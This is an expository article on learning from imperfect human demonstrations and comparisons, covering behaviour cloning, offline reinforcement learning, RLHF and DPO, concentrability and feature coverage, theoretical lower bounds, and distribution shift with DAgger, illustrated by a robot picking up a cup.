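# State coverage and demonstrator optimality in learning from imperfect human feedback

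## How machines learn from demonstrations and comparisons

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as learning to act by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. The machine learns from records of those agents performing the task. In preference learning, a related family of methods, people pick the better of two attempts by the machine and need not perform the task themselves.

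Both families depend on people, who make mistakes, know some parts of a job better than others, and sometimes firmly believe things that are false. Two properties of the data largely determine what a machine can learn from them. *Demonstrator optimality* is how close the teacher's behaviour comes to the best achievable. *State coverage* is how well the data include the situations, and the actions in them, that matter for the behaviour the machine should learn. The two can conflict, because a teacher who never makes mistakes never shows how to recover from them.

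### One task: picking up a cup

Suppose a robot arm must pick up a cup from a table. At each step, the arm and its surroundings are in some *state*, which consists of the angles of the joints, the opening of the gripper and the position of the cup. The arm takes an *action*, such as moving the hand two centimetres to the left or closing the gripper. The next state depends partly on chance, because the cup may slide. Each step also has a *reward*, a number that measures success. The simplest choice here is 1 at the moment the cup leaves the table and 0 at all other times. This set-up is called a Markov decision process if the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of what comes next.

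A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards it collects, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for lifting the cup counts as about 0.82 at step 20 and about 0.55 at step 60.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, give the standard definitions of the remaining quantities. The *value function* is the return that a policy can expect from a given state onwards:

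$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s\Big]$$

The *Q-function*, Q^π(s,a), is the same expectation when the arm first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. When the hand is around the cup, closing the gripper has a high Q-value and swinging the arm sideways has a low one. A policy's overall score, J(π), is the average of V^π over the possible starting states. Its *suboptimality* is the best policy's score minus its own, J(π\*) − J(π). Suppose the best policy always lifts the cup at step 20, while a clumsier one does so half the time and otherwise knocks the cup off the table and never lifts it. The clumsier policy scores 0.41, half the best policy's score, so its suboptimality is also 0.41.

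The last definition matters most for coverage. The *occupancy measure* records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with early visits counting for more:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)$$

The factor 1 − γ makes these numbers add up to one. The score of a policy then takes a very simple form:

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

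Two policies have the same score if they visit the same state-action pairs equally often. Recordings of a policy are roughly samples from its occupancy measure. If the best policy never tips the cup over, the pair "cup on its side, reach for the rim" has zero occupancy, so no recording of that policy will contain it.

### From recordings to a policy

*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy on recorded pairs of state and action. It is ordinary supervised learning, with the state as input and the teacher's action as the correct answer, and training usually maximizes the sum of log π(aᵢ|sᵢ) over the recordings. When there are few enough states to count, the cloned policy reproduces the teacher's action frequencies in each state. For example, if the teacher closed the gripper in 9 of 10 visits to a state, the clone closes it there with probability 0.9. The recordings don't show the clone how to act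 in states they lack. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, model this by letting the clone act uniformly at random in those states. The procedure uses no reward, so the clone cannot distinguish good recorded actions from bad ones.

*Offline reinforcement learning* starts from the same kind of recording with two items added, so that each entry lists the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It too produces a policy, and it gets there without any new interaction. As Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, points out, that is valuable where trying out an unqualified policy is risky or expensive, as in healthcare and driving. A typical algorithm first estimates the Q-function of the best policy by adjusting Q(s,a) towards

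$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where s′ is the recorded next state. It then prefers actions with high estimates. This lets it combine pieces of poor attempts. One recording may show a clean approach and a fumbled grip, another a clumsy approach and a firm grip, and the Q-function can join the good halves. The weakness is the maximum in the formula, which ranges over actions that nobody may have recorded and whose estimates are then guesses. Many algorithms guard against this through *pessimism*, that is, by valuing an option at the low end of what the data allow.

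*Inverse reinforcement learning* also starts from demonstrations, but it outputs a reward function. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe it as learning why an expert acts in a certain way, whereas cloning learns only how. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then turn the reward into a policy, and the reward may still be valid when the table is higher or the arm is longer. But in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterized all the reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal, and found that the set is large. It always includes useless reward functions, such as one that gives every action the same reward and so makes every policy optimal. The classical methods also assume that the demonstrator acts optimally. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, by Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), aims to remove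 that assumption.

### From comparisons to a policy

Preference learning is most familiar from language models. Here the state is a prompt x and, for convenience, the action is a whole response y. The input is a set of comparisons, each with a *chosen response* y_w and a *rejected response* y_l. The output is a policy, though some methods first learn a separate reward function.

To get from choices to numbers one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, under which each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x,y) and the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference in reward. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, with rewards r_A and r_B, the formula is:

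$$\Pr(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the pipeline that was then standard. Developers first fine-tune a model on good example responses, which is behaviour cloning under another name. They sample pairs of responses from this model and ask people to choose. Then they train a *reward model* r_φ, a network that scores responses, by minimizing

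$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Finally, reinforcement learning searches for a policy with high scores that stays close to the *reference model* π_ref, normally the fine-tuned model from which the process began:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

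The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses from the new policy, and it grows as the new policy favours responses that the reference model rarely gives. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. One reason for the penalty is limited coverage. People compared responses from the reference model, so the reward model's scores are trustworthy only for responses similar to those.

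*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the penalized problem:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over all possible responses, which is hopeless in practice. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z term cancels. What remains is a loss in the policy alone:

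$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Minimizing this loss raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. The gradient gives more weight to pairs that the current policy ranks in the wrong order. The solution above also depends strongly on β. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by e¹⁰, roughly 22,000.

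Developers now mix these methods. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the usual components of a language model's post-training. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) distinguishes preference tuning, which relies on a learned judge, from a newer kind of reinforcement learning, which relies on a program, such as a unit test, to check the answer. Recipes differ in which they use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, leaves out DPO but keeps a learned reward model for open-ended quality, which no program can check. It applies the reward model to new responses from the model being trained. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum2's developers used only checkable rewards at the reinforcement learning stage because noise in a reward model could have overwhelmed the training signal.

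### Four kinds of imperfect teacher

"Imperfect" covers several faults that affect the data differently. Suppose an operator with an unsteady hand makes random slips, taking the right action 9 times in 10, independently at each step. The most frequent action in every well-recorded state is then the right one, but a clone that reproduces the operator's action frequencies gets through 20 steps without a slip only about 12% of the time. Random slips can also be useful, because they carry the arm into states that a steadier operator would have missed, and the data then show how the operator responds.

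Some teachers are competent in only part of a task. For example, one operator may approach a cup smoothly but drop it, while another approaches clumsily but grips it well. Kim and colleagues point out that demonstrators can have the same overall level of optimality but specialize in different tasks, in which case ranking them from best to worst isn't informative. Together, their recordings may still cover the whole task.

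Systematic error is harder to deal with. An operator who always grips by the rim will spill every full cup, and more recordings from the same operator will only make the learner more confident in that grip. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should recognize the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers on the subject, as it would if it copied people faithfully. In robotics, a demonstration can also be good for the demonstrator but wrong for the learner. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) includes motions that the robot cannot execute among the flaws in demonstrations.

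A person who misjudges comparisons differs from a flawed demonstrator because the person only labels responses. The model generates them and so determines the coverage. The Bradley-Terry model allows for some disagreement, since at a reward gap of 1 the worse response should win 27% of the time. It does not account for a rater who consistently prefers a confident tone to a correct answer, and a reward model trained on those choices will learn to give higher scores to a confident tone. DPO can make this worse because it gives a pair more weight when the policy disagrees with the label, even if the policy is right and the rater is wrong.

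A learner can sometimes tell from the data how skilled its demonstrators are. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes a scoring model that estimates each demonstrator's level of expertise. When the true levels ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's errors stayed below 0.004. When all the demonstrators were poor, with levels between 0.05 and 0.15, the errors rose to about 0.1 on most tasks, as large as the difference between the best and worst demonstrators.

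### Better teachers or more situations

Anyone collecting human feedback on a limited budget must decide whether to spend it on better teachers or a wider range of situations. A laboratory with money for a hundred hours of recorded robot operation could hire its best operator for all of them, or hire ordinary operators and have them start from tipped cups, cluttered tables and half-failed grasps. Similarly, a company that buys comparisons can hire expert raters for a few prompts or ordinary raters for many.

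Dean Pomerleau recognized this problem around 1990, when he trained a small neural network called ALVINN to steer a van by watching a person drive. He explained in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that because the person keeps to the middle of the road, the network never sees how to recover after straying from it. More data of the same kind does not necessarily help. The Register (2018) reported that an imitation model from the self-driving company Waymo, trained on the equivalent of 30 million examples, obeyed stop signs and traffic lights but often got stuck behind parked cars or even hit them. Average performance on familiar roads is a poor measure of how a system handles such cases, where reliability matters. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, similarly argues that nobody should deploy a policy learned from hospital records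 without quantified confidence that it improves on current practice.

Rashidinejad and colleagues place datasets on a spectrum. Imitation suits the pure expert recordings at one end, and older kinds of offline reinforcement learning suit the data at the other end, which cover every state and action, including many that no sensible policy would choose. Most real datasets lie somewhere between, and a ratio called the *concentrability coefficient* measures how far the data stray from what the best policy would visit. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) ask, "which is more important, high coverage or high optimality?" They tested this by adding varying amounts of noise to the actions of expert policies, which lowers optimality and widens coverage at the same time. Such noise imitates a teacher who makes random mistakes, not one with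 a false belief, so the results do not automatically carry over to the second kind of teacher.

The answer may also depend on what information the learner gets about outcomes. On a robotic pick-and-place task, Kumar and colleagues found that behaviour cloning from expert demonstrations succeeded 14.5% of the time. Offline reinforcement learning reached 85.7% with an equal amount of noisy demonstration data and rewards that marked success. The same algorithm reached only 23.5% on the expert data, even after careful tuning, so most of the gain came with the noisier data. Behaviour cloning could not have used those data in the same way, because its input does not mark failed grasps as failures.

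## What it means for data to cover a state

A dataset covers a state only relative to a policy that would visit it. For example, a robot arm needs recordings of tipped cups only if it sometimes tips the cup. Definitions of coverage that deal with individual states therefore compare the occupancy measure d^π(s,a) of a policy π with the *data distribution* μ(s,a), the probability that a randomly drawn entry of the data holds state s and action a.

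### From support to concentrability

The weakest requirement is *support*, which means that μ(s,a) > 0 wherever d^π(s,a) > 0. Every state-action pair the policy visits then has some chance of appearing in the data, though that chance may be one in a billion.

Concentrability puts a number on how small that chance may get. Rashidinejad and colleagues define the coefficient of a policy π as the largest ratio between the two distributions:

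$$C^{\pi}=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

If C^π is 5, every pair appears in the data at least a fifth as often as the policy visits it. With finitely many states and actions, C^π is finite exactly when the data support π. It cannot fall below 1, because both distributions sum to 1.

*Single-policy concentrability* (C\*) is this coefficient for an optimal policy. *All-policy concentrability* is the largest C^π over all policies, including bad ones. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, credit the original idea to Rémi Munos (2003). Their version must hold at every time step, and for policies whose rule changes from one step to the next.

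A demonstrator who acts optimally produces data with μ = d^{π\*}, so every ratio is 1 and C\* = 1, the best possible value. The same data usually have infinite all-policy concentrability, since they contain no wrong actions. Coverage and optimality are therefore not opposites. When people complain that expert data have poor coverage, they mean that the data cover nothing outside the optimal policy, which the data cover perfectly.

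Giving every pair probability at least μ_min guarantees all-policy coverage, because no coefficient can then exceed 1/μ_min. But Che points out that nearly every position in a game like Go is reachable under some policy, so if the data are spread evenly over all of them, the coefficient grows with the number of positions.

*Feature coverage* avoids counting pairs. Suppose a vector φ(s,a) of d numbers describes each pair, such as the distance from hand to cup and the angle of the gripper, scaled so that its length is at most 1. Feature coverage then requires that the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix

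$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\big[\phi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)^{\top}\big]$$

stay well above zero. A tiny eigenvalue means that the data hardly extend in some direction of feature space. The best achievable value is 1/d, with the data spread equally over all directions. The attraction is that a state may be missing from the data altogether. If the right grip force is a linear function of the cup's weight, recordings of light and heavy cups settle the force for every cup in between.

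### Ten choices in a row

For a single decision, C\* is one divided by the share of the data in which the demonstrator chose the best action. If the demonstrator chose it 90% of the time, C\* is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The same accuracy at each step can give a larger C\* over a sequence of decisions.

Take a task with ten successive choices between two actions, one right and one wrong. A wrong choice leads to a failed state with no way out and no further choices. The optimal policy is certain to reach the tenth choice and get it right. A demonstrator does so only after ten correct choices in a row, so

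$$C^{*}=\frac{1}{\Pr(\text{the demonstrator makes all ten choices correctly})}$$

This compares the distributions step by step, as in the definition from *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022). The discounted occupancy measure gives the same ratios here because each choice belongs to one step, so the discount factor cancels.

C\* is 1 for an optimal demonstrator, 1/0.9¹⁰ (about 2.9) for one who errs 10% of the time, and 2¹⁰ (1,024) for one who picks at random. When half the recordings are optimal and half are random, just over half contain all ten correct choices, so C\* is about 2.

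| Demonstrator | C\*, mistakes final | All-policy, mistakes final | C\*, mistakes recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 | infinite | 1 |
| Errs 10% of the time | 2.9 | 26 | 1.2 |
| Half optimal, half random | 2.0 | 2,048 | 1.6 |
| Random | 1,024 | 1,024 | 4 |

The all-policy figures come from the wrong action at the tenth choice, which is the rarest state-action pair in these data. The 10% demonstrator takes it in just under 4% of the recordings (0.9⁹ × 0.1). In the mixed data, only the random half contains it. The mixed data are therefore better than the 10% demonstrator's on C\* but about 80 times worse on all-policy concentrability. Which dataset has better coverage depends on the policy being considered.

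Even a small share of optimal recordings covers the optimal policy. If a share p of the data comes from an optimal demonstrator, C\* is at most 1/p, whatever the rest contains. For example, if one recording in twenty is optimal, C\* is at most 20.

A low C\* means the data contain the information, but some methods will still fail to use it. A clone that reproduces the action frequencies of the mixed data makes all ten choices correctly only half the time. In this task, a clone's success rate is exactly 1/C\*. A learner that also sees which recordings ended well can do much better by copying only those.

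Now suppose mistakes are recoverable. A wrong choice leads off course, but one of the two actions available there brings the learner back in time for the next choice. From the second choice on, the random demonstrator is on course half the time and chooses correctly in half of those cases, so the right pair appears in a quarter of the data. C\* drops from 1,024 to 4, and it would still be 4 with a hundred choices.

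Recovery need not be that easy to make a difference. Let r be the chance that a demonstrator who is off course gets back at the next step, and p_h the probability that the random demonstrator is on course at choice h. Then

$$p_{h+1}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,p_h+r\,(1-p_h),\qquad p_1=1$$

and the right pair at the tenth choice has probability p₁₀/2. With r = 0.1 this gives a C\* of about 12, and with r = 0.01 about 94. Random data are so bad in the first version of the task mainly because its mistakes are final.

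For the optimal demonstrator C\* is 1 in both versions, although none of the optimal recordings contains the way back on course.

### Coverage, size and variety

C\* describes the process that produces the data, so recording ten times as much data leaves C\* unchanged but yields more useful entries. Among N entries, a state-action pair that the optimal policy visits with frequency d\*(s,a) appears on average at least N·d\*(s,a)/C\* times. In the version with final mistakes, a thousand runs by the 10% demonstrator contain about 349 complete successes. A thousand random runs contain about one on average, and there is a 38% chance that they contain none.

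Variety is different from coverage, and it helps a learner only to the extent that it adds data in states that the policy to be learned will visit. The random demonstrator produces the most varied recordings of the four but has the highest C\*, while the optimal demonstrator produces the same recording every time and has a C\* of 1.

Xie and colleagues define *coverability* as the lowest all-policy concentrability that any data distribution could reach in a given environment. In the ten-choice task with final mistakes, it is 3. From the second choice on, each step has only three possibilities (the right action, the wrong action, or having failed already), and a collector who could start recordings at any point would reach 3 by giving each possibility a third of the data. The figure of 1,024 therefore comes from starting every recording at the beginning and acting at random.

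Coverability never exceeds the number of states times the number of actions, and in structured environments it can be far lower. Chen and Jiang consider an agent that sees images generated from a small number of hidden positions. With 100 positions and four moves, some data distribution achieves a coefficient of 400, no matter how many distinct images the agent could see.

In other environments, no data distribution can cover every policy well. Suppose each wrong choice leads to a new fork instead of a dead end, so that ten binary choices lead to 1,024 different endpoints. Each endpoint is reached with certainty by some policy, but no data distribution can give every endpoint a probability above 1/1,024. All-policy concentrability is therefore at least 1,024 for any data. Chen and Jiang use such a tree to prove that some restriction on the environment is unavoidable. In their version, every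 endpoint gives a reward of 1 with probability one half, except one whose probability is higher by ε. Finding that endpoint takes on the order of A^H/ε² samples, where A is the number of actions and H the number of steps, even if the learner chooses the data distribution. For ten binary choices and ε = 0.1, that is about 100,000 samples.

An optimal demonstrator still gives C\* = 1 in this tree. Its demonstrations contain the result of a search that was too large for the learner to do itself. In environments like this one, a good demonstrator helps the learner more than any plausible amount of extra variety in the data.

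### What no algorithm can learn

C\* is infinite if the data never include some action that the optimal policy takes. For example, suppose option A appears in every recording and always gives a reward of 0.5. Options B and C never appear, and one of them gives 1 while the other gives 0. The data are the same whichever is better. Compared with choosing A, choosing B or C gains 0.5 in one case and loses 0.5 in the other. Averaged over the two cases, every learner therefore falls short of the best option by 0.5, however many recordings it has.

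Steier states that, in general, consistent policy improvement is impossible without further assumptions when C\* is infinite. This result assumes that rewards and transitions for recorded state-action pairs give no information about unrecorded ones. Chen and Jiang consider failure from missing data trivial because it reflects only an adversarial choice of data, and they look for failures that remain even when the data are chosen favourably.

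A finite C\* does not guarantee success either. Mao (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Additional Covering Distributions*, gives an example with four states. From state 1, going right leads to state 2, which gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Going left leads to state 3, and left again to state 4, which gives a slightly larger reward, 1/γ, to make up for the delay. Both routes are optimal. Suppose the data cover states 1 and 2, the whole first route, and the learner knows the exact optimal value of each action there. The two first moves tie, so it may go left. It has no data on state 3, and if it goes right there, it returns to state 1. It can then move back and forth between the two states forever and receive no reward.

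The data covered an optimal policy, but not the one the learner ended up with. The example requires a tie between two actions, so it no longer holds if one action is best by a clear margin. It also no longer holds if the learner avoids poorly covered options, as pessimistic methods do.

#### Why feature coverage is not enough

A learner may still be able to estimate the value of an action missing from the data if features link the unrecorded state-action pairs to the recorded ones. This works in a one-step problem: when values are linear in d features and the data cover all directions, ordinary least squares recovers the values with a squared error of order d/n from n samples. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that this guarantee does not extend to problems with many steps. They assume that the values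 of every policy are exactly linear in the features and that the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix is 1/d, the largest possible value. Even so, any algorithm may need on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value over H steps.

With 20 features and 10 steps, for example, the construction has ten ordinary states and one special state at each step, or 110 states in total. The data contain the ordinary states, with both actions equally often, but never the special states. The feature vector of each special state is the sum of ten ordinary feature vectors, divided by √10 to keep its length at 1.

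- One of the two actions leads from any state to the special state of the next step. For that action, all ordinary states of a step have the same value.
- By linearity, the special state is worth √10 times that common value.
- The ordinary states pay nothing until the last step, so their value for that action equals the value of the next special state. Each step back towards the start therefore multiplies the value by √10, and ten steps multiply it by 100,000.

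At the last step, the ordinary states give a random reward of +1 or −1. Either the expected reward is 0, and a policy that starts in the first special state has value 0, or the expected reward is 0.00001, and the policy has value 1. These rewards are the only evidence in the data about which case holds, and telling the two cases apart takes about ten billion samples.

The same difficulty affects finding a good policy. Adding a first step to the construction, where the agent chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering the special state, is enough to show this. *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) extends the failure to tasks without a fixed end. In its construction, no number of samples is enough when feature coverage is merely good, and even with the best possible coverage, the number of samples needed is exponential in d.

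Concentrability would have revealed the problem here, because every policy begins in a state that the data lack, which makes C\* infinite even though feature coverage is perfect. Wang and colleagues show that learning becomes feasible if the features in the data at each step also cover those that the target policy encounters one step later. But the error bound is multiplied by a factor at each step, and a factor of 2 over ten steps again gives 1,024.

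#### Why all-policy concentrability can fail

With all-policy concentrability, the data cover everything that any policy could reach. The learner also needs assumptions about value functions. It typically searches a class of candidates, such as all the functions that a given neural network can represent. *Realizability* means that the class contains the true optimal Q-function. *Completeness*, a stronger condition, means that applying the update r + γ max Q(s′,a′), averaged over next states, to any candidate gives a function that is also in the class.

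Chen and Jiang prove that completeness and all-policy concentrability together are enough. The number of samples required is proportional to the coefficient C and to the logarithm of the number of candidates, and does not depend on the number of states. But completeness is an awkward assumption, because adding a single function to the class can destroy it, whereas a larger network can only help realizability. Chen and Jiang suspected that realizability would not be enough in place of completeness, but could not prove it.

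Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved it two years later in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In their theorem, the all-policy coefficient is at most 16, and there are two actions and only two candidate value functions, which include the correct values of every policy. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples at least on the order of the cube root of the number of states. This minimum grows tenfold when the number of states grows a thousandfold, and there is no limit on the number of states.

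The learner in the construction faces one real decision, at the start, between a sure option and a gamble. Up to a common discount factor, the sure option gives a reward of 3/8 per step. The gamble leads to a random state from a hidden group of "planted" intermediate states, and from there to either state X, with reward 1, or state Y, with reward 0. The gamble is worth taking only if X is likely enough. However, the data contain transitions from all the intermediate states, planted or not, and the unplanted ones lead to Y or to a third state, Z.

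| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a planted state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an unplanted state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Overall share of X, Y and Z in the data | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Better first move | sure option | gamble |

The overall shares are the same in both worlds. The payoff of Z differs between them, but the data don't include it. This omission doesn't affect concentrability because no policy can reach Z. The learner can infer almost nothing from a single visit to each intermediate state. It would have to see the same states repeatedly to work out which are planted, and repeats are rare in a large enough environment.

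The problem would be trivial if the data came only from the planted states, because the share of transitions into X would be the number the learner needs. It is hard because the data also include states that no policy can reach, and the learner cannot tell which they are. Foster and colleagues call this *over-coverage*. Che gives the example of a cleaning robot whose data include episodes that begin on a shelf it could never reach by itself.

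Requiring the data to come from policies acting in the environment removes the unreachable states but does not solve the whole problem. Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem for such data, in which the distribution favours states that policies seldom reach. The number of samples must then grow either polynomially with the number of states or exponentially with the concentrability coefficient or the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). Both theorems depend on random transitions. In a deterministic environment, realizability and all-policy concentrability are sufficient. Both theorems also describe worst cases, so they rule out a general guarantee, but learning may still succeed on a particular robot.

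Whole trajectories are more informative than isolated transitions. Che reports that Tkachuk and colleagues (2024) proved a positive result for data made up of whole trajectories, assuming all-policy concentrability and that every policy's values are linear in d features. Under these assumptions, about C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε² trajectories are enough to come within ε of the best return, where C is the concentrability coefficient and H is the number of steps. This number is polynomial but still enormous. With C = 2, ten steps, 20 features and a tolerated loss of 1 out of a possible 10, it is about 26 trillion trajectories before constant factors.

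Data rarely covers all policies in practice, so theorists have also tried requiring coverage of only one good policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) observes that earlier work had relaxed the requirements on either the data or the function class, but never both. Mao's comparison of later methods shows that relaxing both tends to require an extra assumption or weaken the guarantee. Some methods assume a clear gap between the best action and the next best, and others guarantee only to match the best policy under a penalty for straying from the data.

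Whole trajectories do not remove that difficulty by themselves. Che reports that Jia and colleagues (2024) proved that single-policy coverage is insufficient, even with whole trajectories, if the function class is only known to contain the values of a single policy. Che knew of no result for the intermediate case, where the class contains the values of every policy and the trajectories cover one policy, but suspected that learning is possible there.

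## Distribution shift in imitation

A clone that copied a flawless demonstrator exactly would never leave the recorded states. Real clones are networks fitted to a limited number of recordings, so they make small errors, and these errors can lead them to states that their training data lack. This is called *distribution shift*. For example, a cloned arm might close its gripper a little too early and tip the cup. No recording contains a tipped cup, so the arm's next action is a guess, which is more likely to be wrong than the previous action and may push the cup off the table. The same data can therefore have a concentrability coefficient of 1 for the demonstrator's policy and an infinite one for the clone's.

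### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much harm distribution shift can do. Suppose a task has T steps, each with an undiscounted reward between 0 and 1, and the clone chooses a different action from the demonstrator in a fraction ε of the states the demonstrator visits.

Until the first disagreement, the clone and the demonstrator do the same thing, so the clone is still in familiar states. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the T steps is at most Tε. After that the data say nothing about how the clone behaves, and it may lose the full reward at every remaining step, which is at most T. Multiplying the two gives

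$$J(\pi^{*})-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;T\cdot T\varepsilon\;=\;T^{2}\varepsilon$$

With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 100. That is all the reward there is, so the guarantee is empty.

Some tasks are nearly this bad. If the clone has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and its first mistake loses all reward from that step on, it loses on average about 0.5 steps' worth of reward in a 10-step task and 2 in a 20-step task. Doubling the length almost quadruples the loss, and in a 100-step task the loss reaches about 37 steps' worth.

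### Training on the learner's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, changed where the training states come from. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner clones the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task itself, mistakes included.
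3. For every state the learner reached, the expert supplies the action that would have been right there.
4. These labels join all the earlier data, and the learner trains again on the whole set. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

The error rate ε now refers to states that the learner visits. To bound the loss, imagine a series of hybrid policies, where hybrid k follows the learner for k steps and then hands control to the expert. Hybrid 0 is the expert and hybrid T is the learner. Two neighbouring hybrids differ in a single action, which the learner takes in a state it reached by itself and after which the expert takes over. Let u be the most that one wrong action can cost under those conditions. Each link in the series then costs at most u times the chance of a disagreement at that step, and over T links

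$$J(\pi^{*})-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

With 100 steps, a 1% error rate and u = 1, the bound is 1. If the expert needs five steps to repair a mistake and loses the reward for each one, the bound is 5.

The bound depends on u, which measures *recoverability*. When a car drifts towards the edge of its lane, u is small because a good driver can steer back. If the car goes over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. In the ten-choice task, where mistakes are final, expert labels for the failed states would be useless.

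The comparison of 100 with 1 also somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. It assumes the same ε in both cases, but a learner that must fit the unfamiliar states its mistakes lead to, as well as the familiar ones, may have a higher error rate. The full guarantee also requires on the order of uT training rounds.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track that the kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the correct steering. The learner was a linear function of an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. With plain cloning, extra laps by the expert did not reduce falls, because most laps were very similar. DAgger used one lap of data per round. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did.

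In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against obstacles because no demonstration included that position. DAgger's data eventually included it. Letting the expert take control part of the time in the early rounds increased Mario's average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long. Ross and colleagues suspect that this kept the data from filling up with examples of Mario stuck in the same spot.

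DAgger's gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where a learner reads a word letter by letter and uses its guess for each letter to help predict the next. Character accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, so there is little distribution shift to correct.

### When cloning is enough

The quadratic bound takes ε as given and does not specify how many recordings a learner needs to reach it. Accounting for that number gives a result more favourable to cloning than the bound suggests.

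Take a deterministic expert and a learner that chooses from a finite set Π of deterministic policies, one of which is the expert's. The learner picks a policy that agrees with the expert in all n recordings. Consider a candidate that would disagree with the expert somewhere in more than a fraction p of the expert's runs. The chance that n recordings fail to expose it is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below e^(−pn). Adding up this chance over all the candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy disagrees with the expert in at most a fraction

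$$p=\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

of runs. The number of steps does not appear. With a million candidates, 1,000 recordings and 99% confidence, p is 1.8%, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. The clone therefore loses at most 1.8% of the highest possible return.

The same reasoning applies to policies that act partly at random when behaviour cloning uses the usual log loss. The sum of log π(a|s) over a recording is the log-probability of the whole recording, apart from terms that the policy cannot affect, so maximizing it fits whole recordings, not just isolated steps. If one rule governs all the steps, a recording of T steps tests that rule T times. The error rate per step therefore falls as T grows, which cancels one of the two factors of T. The other factor is only the size of the total reward. Without further assumptions, even a learner that can question the expert as it goes cannot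 do better in general.

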